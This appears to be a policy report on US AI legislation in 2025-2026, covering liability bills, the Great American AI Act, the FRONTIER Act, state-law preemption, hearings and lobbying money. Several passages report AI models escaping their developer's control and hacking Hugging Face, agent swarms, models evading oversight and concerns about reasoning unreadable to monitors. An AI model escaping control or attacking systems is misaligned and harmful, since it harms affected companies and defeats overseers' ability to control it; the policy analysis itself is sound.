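A year earlier, in September 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, had introduced a bill with a different kind of liability, the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for harm from a defective design or a missing warning. Courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and the bill would settle that for AI. In a product liability case, the court asks whether the product was unreasonably dangerous, so the developer's intent doesn't matter. Product liability suits an injured customer better than a hacked company,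 because traditional product law mostly deals with injuries and damaged property, and a business whose data was stolen may have suffered neither.

### The September 30 hearing

Hawley promoted the new liability bill at a September 30, 2026, hearing of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. Sam Altman declined an invitation to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and was working with Congress on safety legislation.

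Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing law could partly address hacks by AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive business practices, and state courts can adapt old principles of negligence to new technology. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, was less sure that current laws and regulations gave a clear answer. Ohm also warned that the need to prove intent could limit criminal cases, and suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack.

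For AI-related cyber incidents that cause death or serious physical injury, Ohm went further and recommended strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm even if it took every sensible precaution. Victims then don't have to investigate the inside of an AI company, and the developer has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. Strict liability also makes careful companies pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented, which is presumably why Ohm limited it to death and serious injury. Because of that limit, it would not have helped Hugging Face.

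Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, focused more on preventing the next incident. He wanted Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which qualified outside researchers get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. This would address a weakness of S. 2938, whose testers might see a model only after it had run for months inside the company. Hobbhahn also wanted developers to monitor their agents and keep human-readable records of the models' reasoning. He warned that within 12 months models might develop languages that humans can't understand, and said that nobody has a reliable way to monitor such systems.

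Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's nondisparagement agreement, now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He expects future swarms of agents to be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and sees a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. He asked Congress to make developers share their incident logs with third parties and disclose how much computing power they devote to keeping AI under control. He also wanted the government to direct computing power away from automated AI research, which would interfere with the companies' plans more than any other proposal at the hearing.

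Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, testified about an attack on a water utility. An AI model had guided the attacker toward the utility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials. Because a person was behind the attack, prosecutors could charge the attacker under the existing hacking law. AI agents can do serious damage without going rogue. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, also testified. The witnesses mostly agreed that developers will lose the ability to control frontier systems, even inside test environments.

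Most of the subcommittee's Republicans were more worried about China than about liability. Rick Scott of Florida said the country had to "continue to be competitive with AI", and Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but did not want to fall behind. Kokotajlo replied that slowing American development would slow China's progress too. Hawley disagreed with most of his party and with the White House, which had announced a voluntary safety accord with AI companies the day before. He argued that if an agent crashes a hospital's emergency room, its maker should pay, as with any other product. He also rejected the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law.

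Democrats mainly wanted mandatory standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments would not be enough, and Blumenthal urged his colleagues to support S. 2938. Ruben Gallego of Arizona complained that companies had no duty to report rogue models and that there was no universal kill switch. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, also asked the witnesses about incident reporting, so senators from both parties showed some interest in at least that part of Lieu and Moran's bill.

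## Why did the broader bipartisan bills turn on state AI laws?

California, New York and Illinois have already enacted some of the requirements that Democrats asked for at the September hearing, such as incident reporting. AI companies, the Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress wanted a single national standard that would override state laws, which is called preemption. Democrats wanted federal safety rules that most Republicans wouldn't otherwise accept. The broader bills of 2026 were attempts to trade preemption for those rules.

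### Why preemption needed Democratic votes

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws aimed at AI. They used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, so they needed no Democratic votes and offered Democrats nothing in return. The moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing", in the words of *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Hawley and forty state attorneys general from both parties objected. Cruz tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money, but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Marsha Blackburn's amendment to remove it.

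House Republican leaders then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump supported the idea, declaring in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. The leaders gave up in early December after members of both parties resisted.

Trump signed an executive order on December 11 that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told his advisers to draft a national standard for Congress. But a president can't repeal a state law, and the task force could win only if judges found that a law conflicted with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. To override state laws reliably, Republicans needed an act of Congress, which usually required 60 Senate votes outside reconciliation. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favors free enterprise, concluded that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise.

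### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who also sponsored the House whistleblower bill, had supported the 2025 moratorium. He spent months looking for a Democrat to work with on preemption and eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to Bullock, Trahan acted because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, the model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

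Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4 as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before it is introduced in Congress. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The two argued in an op-ed that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft ran to 269 pages and covered subjects ranging from school curricula to liquid cooling for data centers. Its safety duties would apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, each developer would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it does about those risks. It would have to report critical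 safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to check its work.

Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency provisions copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. But federal enforcement could make the same requirements stronger. Bullock writes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework, and that the state has no realistic way to require a better one. The draft would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards. It would also authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, the department's AI testing body, nearly seven times its current budget.

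In return, the draft *Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on civil rights and product liability, and laws about AI systems already in use.

The line between development and use is hard to draw, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also notes. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm. The law regulates use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and the draft counts retraining as development. Bullock expects judges to look at what a law does in practice. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses in a way that states weren't allowed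 to.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives a much shorter list of the laws at stake. It says the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated images, audio and video. However, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft's text doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override parts of Texas and Colorado law too, and might override state laws protecting children from chatbots, such as Idaho's.

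The preemption would last three years, which Trahan's office presented as a way to keep Congress engaged. But the requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports and audits would expire on the same day. Companies would have a year to arrange their first audit and would need another every six months, so they would complete only about four before the requirement expired. The old state laws could presumably take effect again then, but states would have lost three years in which to write better ones.

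### Who objected to the draft

Members of both parties objected to the draft, mostly because it would preempt state AI laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), so even a bill that satisfied both parties in the House might have failed later.

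Safety groups liked much of the draft but thought it gave up too much by preempting state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had been running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before the draft came out. ARI's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) warned that the draft would freeze state laws protecting children, workers and consumers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and supported the outside audits, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

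Steinhauser's test explains why a draft with strong safety provisions could still lose support from people who don't work on frontier AI. A parent worried about chatbots gets little from an audit of biological weapons risk and might lose a state law that deals with the problem. The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

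NetChoice, a technology trade group, had the opposite complaint, that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. The draft would partly address this by letting companies impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules on their auditors, but auditors would still see unredacted records.

The sponsors' main reply to the states was that states would keep a role in enforcement. State attorneys general could receive companies' confidential reports and sue over violations, which Trahan's office said would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". But if the US attorney general filed a case over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop while the federal one continued, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a company could therefore protect it by suing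 it and then doing very little.

Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. But he also thought it would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block the stronger state laws he expected over the next three years. He would accept preemption that matched the federal duties one for one. He predicted that most AI safety groups would support the bill or become neutral if the sponsors limited preemption to state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

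### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, the same six members introduced something quite close to that, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They developed this separate bill from the safety part of the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the sponsors, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the text. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

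It is easy to confuse the two texts because they share sponsors and many definitions, but they offer different bargains.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those specifically regulating AI model development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Who publishes a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
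| Who hires a licensed verifier | The same companies | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years |
| Emergency orders to stop a model | No | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary |
| Whistleblower protection | For reports of violations of federal law | None |

The sponsors dropped the whistleblower section, which Bullock had criticized because it didn't cover dangers that don't violate any law. Fixing it would have been better. They also left out the draft's $100 million a year for CAISI and gave the main regulatory role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

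### What counts as a catastrophe

The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as S. 2938, but explicitly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The under secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but couldn't lower it as training became more efficient.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

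- gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition requires a "single incident," so if a model's agents carried out 100 unrelated thefts of $50 million each, none would meet it, even though the total would be $5 billion. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

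The July hack of Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models seems to have caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but OpenAI would probably have had to report it because the bill treats "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident regardless of the damage. The bill excludes some behavior during tests, but only for models that deceive their developers, so it avoids the loophole in the AI Kill Switch Act. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

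### How the audits would work

Companies in the middle tier would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. A company could pass the audit by following a weak framework, so the verifier's assessment is the more important check.

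Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, the expected loss is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion. The model passes on a simple comparison of averages, even though few people would knowingly accept that chance of disaster. The bill doesn't require this exact calculation, and verifiers could give more weight to the worst outcomes. But the most useful models would meet a standard based on benefits most easily, and they may also be the most dangerous.

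Verifiers also need a reason to be strict, since companies choose and pay them. Bullock warns that auditors under Illinois's law, which has no licensing system, could compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved lacked adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. However, a licensed verifier could be sued over a catastrophe only for willful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone. That protection might attract good firms to a risky business, but it would leave losing the license as almost the only penalty for careless work.

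### Stopping a model under the FRONTIER Act

Bullock had complained that the June draft didn't make clear what would happen if a company's safeguards were inadequate. The new bill partly addresses this by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the model is used only inside the company. A verifier that found such a risk would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours. Unlike the order in the AI Kill Switch Act, a suspension or restriction under this bill could come before any incident.

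If the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1, the company would have until March 11 to request a hearing. The Secretary would then have up to 30 days to decide, and would have to show adequate evidence for the order. The provisional order would expire by April 15, but the Secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order and renew that with new findings. The company could challenge the decision in federal court only after a final order, unless it had a constitutional claim. Its main product could therefore be offline for about six weeks before a judge considered whether the Secretary's facts were right. The judge could overturn the order only if it was unlawful or unreasonable, which is harder to show than that the Secretary was wrong.

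In exchange, the bill would protect companies by making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, with none of these hearings or deadlines, to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have asked a court to stop such an order, though the government might have replied that its concern was foreign access, not an imminent catastrophe.

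### The narrower preemption clause

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, sponsors wrote the clause with the same three state laws in mind: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The clause expressly exempts state laws protecting minors, which removes one of the strongest objections to the June draft. On a plain reading, states could still require developers to take reasonable care or pay for damage, since neither is a disclosure, audit or reporting rule.

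But the clause could block state rules that the bill doesn't replace with federal ones. It stops states from requiring developers to report safety incidents involving "an AI model", while the bill's own reporting duty applies only to frontier models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about a tenth of the computation needed to count as one. So a state might be unable to make the developer of a similar model report a serious accident, even though no federal rule would require the report. A court could avoid that result by relying on the clause's heading, which refers to "frontier AI", and Congress could easily fix the text.

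The clause also bars only "new substantive obligations". California could argue that SB 53's obligations aren't new because the law is already in force. The sponsors evidently meant to cover existing laws too, and the phrase may refer to any duty beyond those in federal law. But a company relying on the bill to end its state obligations would probably face a lawsuit first.

The larger objection is that this preemption would never expire. If the federal audits proved weak, California couldn't strengthen its own, and Congress would have no deadline to reconsider. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, admitted that the bill was "not perfect" but argued that Congress needed one that could become law. The July text was clearly better than the June one for a member worried mostly about catastrophic risk, but it could be worse for a state legislator planning tougher rules on frontier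 models.

### The Senate's version of the trade

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, the two people with the most control over an AI bill's progress, were negotiating one with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also gave her views. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

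The senators had published no text by mid-September, so the best account of their plans is *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), which draws on interviews with Senate aides and others. Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

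A duty of care goes further than a duty to publish and follow a safety plan. A company that carefully followed a mediocre plan could still breach its duty of care if a sensible developer would have done more. That should appeal to safety groups, because the standard can rise as better safeguards become available. Companies have reason to dislike it, since they might learn what the law required only after a judge had ruled against them. Their legal risk would depend on who could sue, since injured customers would probably bring many more cases than the Justice Department.

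The role of the courts was also unsettled, because negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have. If officials could block a model first and defend the decision in court later, they could act before a dangerous release, but a mistaken order might cost a company months of sales. Requiring officials to persuade a judge first would protect the company better, but the government would need strong evidence about a model that perhaps only the company understood well.

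The dispute over testing was more open. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the fight was over who would run the tests. Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Klobuchar also wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Cruz described the project as a bill about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which leaves out hacking and loss of control.

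The range of risks in the bill also mattered, because SB 53 covers cyberattacks and models that evade control, and a federal law limited to biological and nuclear threats could fairly replace only part of it. If the federal duties had covered only the risks Cruz described but the bill had overridden all of SB 53, California would have lost protection against the kind of break-in that had alarmed Congress that summer.

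### What S. 2938 could offer in a trade

Hawley and Blumenthal offered no such exchange. S. 2938 contains no preemption clause, so a company would have to join the Energy Department's testing program and keep complying with state laws. Even without a clause, a federal law can override a state law if a company can't obey both or if the state law obstructs the federal one. But a company can give its model to federal testers and also publish a safety framework in California, so courts would have little reason to find a conflict.

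This spared the bill the objections that had defeated the moratorium and damaged the Great American AI Act. State attorneys general and groups defending state laws on children or workers had nothing to lose from it. Bullock called it one of the few bold exceptions among federal AI bills, most of which avoided offending anyone.

S. 2938 also gave companies and pro-preemption Republicans no reason to accept a burden they disliked. Cruz could have supported the FRONTIER Act and told companies that they would have fewer state rules to follow, but he couldn't promise them that under S. 2938. Adding a preemption clause would have made Cruz more likely to support the bill, but it would have made it harder for Hawley, who had fought the moratorium, to support his own bill.

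The testing program in S. 2938 still had value as part of another senator's deal. Cantwell had proposed similar tests at the Energy Department's national laboratories, and Blackburn had already put a similar program into her own larger draft. But in either case, the senators negotiating the larger bill would have decided which state laws to give up in exchange for the program.

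## Who backed these bills, and who opposed them?

Hawley and Blumenthal had worked together on AI for more than two years before they introduced S. 2938. In 2023, Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. At one of their hearings that May, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that the government license the most capable AI models.

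### From licensing to testing

On September 8, 2023, the two senators announced a framework for AI legislation that began with licensing by an independent oversight body. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections" and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the framework's other parts as legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

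The framework had some support from industry. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling it "a strong and positive step". The center, which worked on catastrophic risks from AI, also endorsed the framework and particularly liked the idea of licensing general-purpose models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

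S. 2938 would require much less of companies. Licensing became one option for the Energy Department to study and report on to Congress, and a program within that department replaced the independent body. Hawley pursued legal accountability through separate liability bills with Durbin and Murphy. By September 2026 he was describing S. 2938 modestly, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "to put a little more process around it".

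Another group of senators had proposed federal testing in the meantime. On December 19, 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act with Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. (Jerry Moran is not the Nathaniel Moran who later cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act in the House.) The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department (U.S. Senate, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, 2024) to test frontier models for extreme risks before deployment (MacKenzie, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*).

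Romney and the cosponsors limited their bill to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, presents it entirely as a national-security measure. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, 15 days after its introduction, but it had proposed federal testing before release, with bipartisan sponsors, nine months before S. 2938. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed testing for a much longer list of harms, including job losses and damage to civil liberties, which gave more people a reason to support their bill.

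### Different reasons for the same bill

Senator Josh Hawley's case for S. 2938 was mainly about power. In his office's announcement, he objected to letting national security, civil liberties and labor protections "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal complained about untested products, an argument closer to a consumer advocate's. Two months earlier, the two senators had introduced a bill on data rights and AI companies' use of pirated creative works for training.

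Hawley and Blumenthal could support the bill without agreeing on much else. Hawley could use federal test results to argue that Big Tech was hurting workers, and Blumenthal could use them to argue for product safety rules. It is easier to agree on a bill that collects information than on one that decides how to use it, which may be why they narrowed their licensing plan to a testing program.

Neither senator mentioned human extinction in the announcement, although their bill would have the Energy Department study threats to humanity's existence. A year later, the break-ins had given them a more urgent argument than jobs or civil liberties. In their letter asking for a vote, they warned that AI agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure", Solender reported.

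Other sponsors had narrower aims. Grassley took up the whistleblower bill after questioning OpenAI about its employee agreements in 2024 as part of his oversight work. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran gave catastrophic harm as their reason for a kill switch. Solender reports that Lieu also privately suggested that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House.

Obernolte and Trahan tried to combine safety with a case for growth. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the op-ed that accompanied their June draft, argued for a national framework that "protects Americans, supports innovation, and ensures the US leads the world". That wording could appeal to both a Republican who had supported blocking state AI laws and a Democrat who wanted outside audits. Trahan also cared about which agency would be in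 charge, and told an audience in September that their bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of inside the national-security agencies. S. 2938, with its classified tests at the Energy Department, is closer to the arrangement she criticized.

Bipartisan interest in AI legislation didn't always mean interest in strict rules. In September 2026, Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, the Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, were forming an Innovators Caucus to involve small AI businesses in writing a federal framework.

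### Which groups endorsed what

Safety groups supported most of these bills, but different groups backed different ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for AI Policy both backed Romney's bill. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, called it the first federal bill with robust oversight of frontier systems. MIRI later welcomed S. 2938 as a first step. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act in its sponsors' announcement, and the National Whistleblower Center campaigned for Grassley's bill.

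Preemption mattered a great deal to ARI, which supported Romney's proposal for a federal testing office but opposed the Great American AI Act. The union leaders who rejected that draft were also protecting state laws, so their opposition is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted federal testing without preemption.

The broadest gathering of people who wanted tougher AI rules was the Pro-Human AI Assembly, held in Washington on September 15, 2026. The Future of Life Institute organized the all-day event around 33 principles it had published in March, including that humans should stay in charge of AI and be able to hold its makers accountable. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) lists religious leaders from several denominations, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and child-safety advocates among the participants. Some of the advocates were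 parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported beforehand that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, would also take part.

The main attraction was a joint appearance by Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump White House adviser. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative, but "as American as apple pie". Bannon, who spoke next, said that "American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". Both men distrusted the companies, as Hawley and Blumenthal did, and that was evidently enough for Bannon to appear with Sanders.

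Sanders and Bannon disagreed sharply about China, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. The United States would have trouble doing both, because China has little reason to sign a pause with a country that is trying to shut it out of the industry.

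The speakers mostly agreed that the country needed stronger safeguards, but not on what those should be. Sanders planned to introduce a ban on developing superintelligence the following week with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, while Trahan told the audience that her bill should "just be the start". *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the event. The event was encouraging for S. 2938 but not directly useful, because attendees such as religious leaders and bereaved parents had endorsed the general cause of controlling AI, and it is harder to persuade a senator to vote for testing at the Energy Department.

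### The opponents' arguments

Opponents most often argued that rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. The effect would depend on how long the rules delayed releases. If federal testing held up every American release by two weeks, it would use up 8 to 15 percent of the three-to-six-month lead that DeepSeek estimated for the leading models. The delay wouldn't grow with each new model, because companies could work on the next one during testing.

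A two-week delay therefore seems worth accepting to learn whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. But S. 2938 sets no deadline for finishing a test, and a six-month delay could erase the whole U.S. lead. The China argument is thus much stronger against the bill as written than against federal testing in general, and Congress could address most of it by adding a time limit.

Some Republicans wanted the industry to propose rules before Congress did. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, but told Roll Call that the industry should start something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to regulate itself. Congress could then write some of the industry's rules into law and punish companies that broke them. Companies know more than Congress about containing their own models, but the July break-in at Hugging Face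 happened during one of OpenAI's own tests, so it's hard to see why Congress should wait for the companies to set the standard.

Investors mostly wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook in place of state laws. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz became the main funder of this position. A startup that has to follow different rules in many states may spend money on lawyers instead of engineers, while a large company can afford both. That is a fair argument for one set of rules, but it doesn't settle how strict they should be. It's also a weak argument against S. 2938, since few startups could pay for 10^26 operations of training, though some might modify a larger company's model.

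Free-market writers objected more to federal power itself. Dean Ball, for example, complained about a "veto point". NetChoice worried that auditors under the Great American AI Act would expose trade secrets. That concern applies even more to S. 2938, which would let the government demand a model's weights.

### What the AI companies asked for

The companies' positions were harder to classify. NPR reports that in September 2026, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development after warnings from current and former employees. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to the campaign for light regulation.

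In October, Politico reported that Anthropic's representatives had been quietly showing members of Congress a frontier AI bill the company had written. According to the fullest summary, Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

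The FRONTIER Act uses the same casualty and damage figures but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Going by Reuters' summary, Anthropic's list would not cover a model that helped someone make nerve gas unless the model also did something on the list.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its frontier models. The company could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. To stop the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

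Suppose an evaluator finds on a Monday that a model already on sale can escape its developer's control. The evaluator could wait until Thursday to tell the Commerce Department, whose lawyers would then have to prepare a case and persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent. Customers could use the model in the meantime unless the company chose to withdraw it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could instead issue a provisional order first and defend it afterward.

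Anthropic had an interest in requiring a judge, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw models in June without a hearing. Wanting a hearing is fair, but a bill that guaranteed one could be too weak for an emergency. A better compromise might let the department suspend a model for a few days while it went to court.

Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked draft bill weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators wouldn't need a license, the same weakness Bullock saw in Illinois's audit law, and the payment rule wouldn't stop a company from hiring a friendlier evaluator next time. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

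The leak was awkward because Anthropic had been the main corporate supporter of stricter rules. In its draft, Anthropic still asked for more than the companies had voluntarily committed to. Congress can use a company's technical knowledge without accepting all of its terms.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides also tried to influence who would write the law, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 helping candidates of both parties who were friendly to the industry and punishing its critics. A second network, Public First, launched a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Brad Carson, who runs ARI, also heads Public First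 Action, the nonprofit behind Public First.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to Public First Action |
| Spending for or against candidates | $37.6 million | At least $26.4 million |

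The figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's project tracking the technology industry's political money. The Public First total combines $18.49 million for its Democratic arm, from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), and $7.88 million for its Republican arm, from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Transformer took both numbers from federal election data as of December 1. Citation Needed gives a lower total for Public First, $23.3 million, so the comparison with Leading the Future is approximate.

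The networks announced larger fundraising totals than these. Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The lead committee reported receiving $50.3 million by the end of 2025 and having $39.3 million left, according to Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February, bringing the total to about $75 million. The rest of the announced money may have been pledges or gifts to an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

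Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it in ten days. Public First Action keeps most of its donors secret. By September 30 its two party arms had raised $29.2 million, about 80 percent of it through Public First Action. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized this secrecy because the network wants AI companies to be more open. Most of the named individual donors work or have worked in AI, including Anthropic's Jan Leike, who gave $100,000 to each arm.

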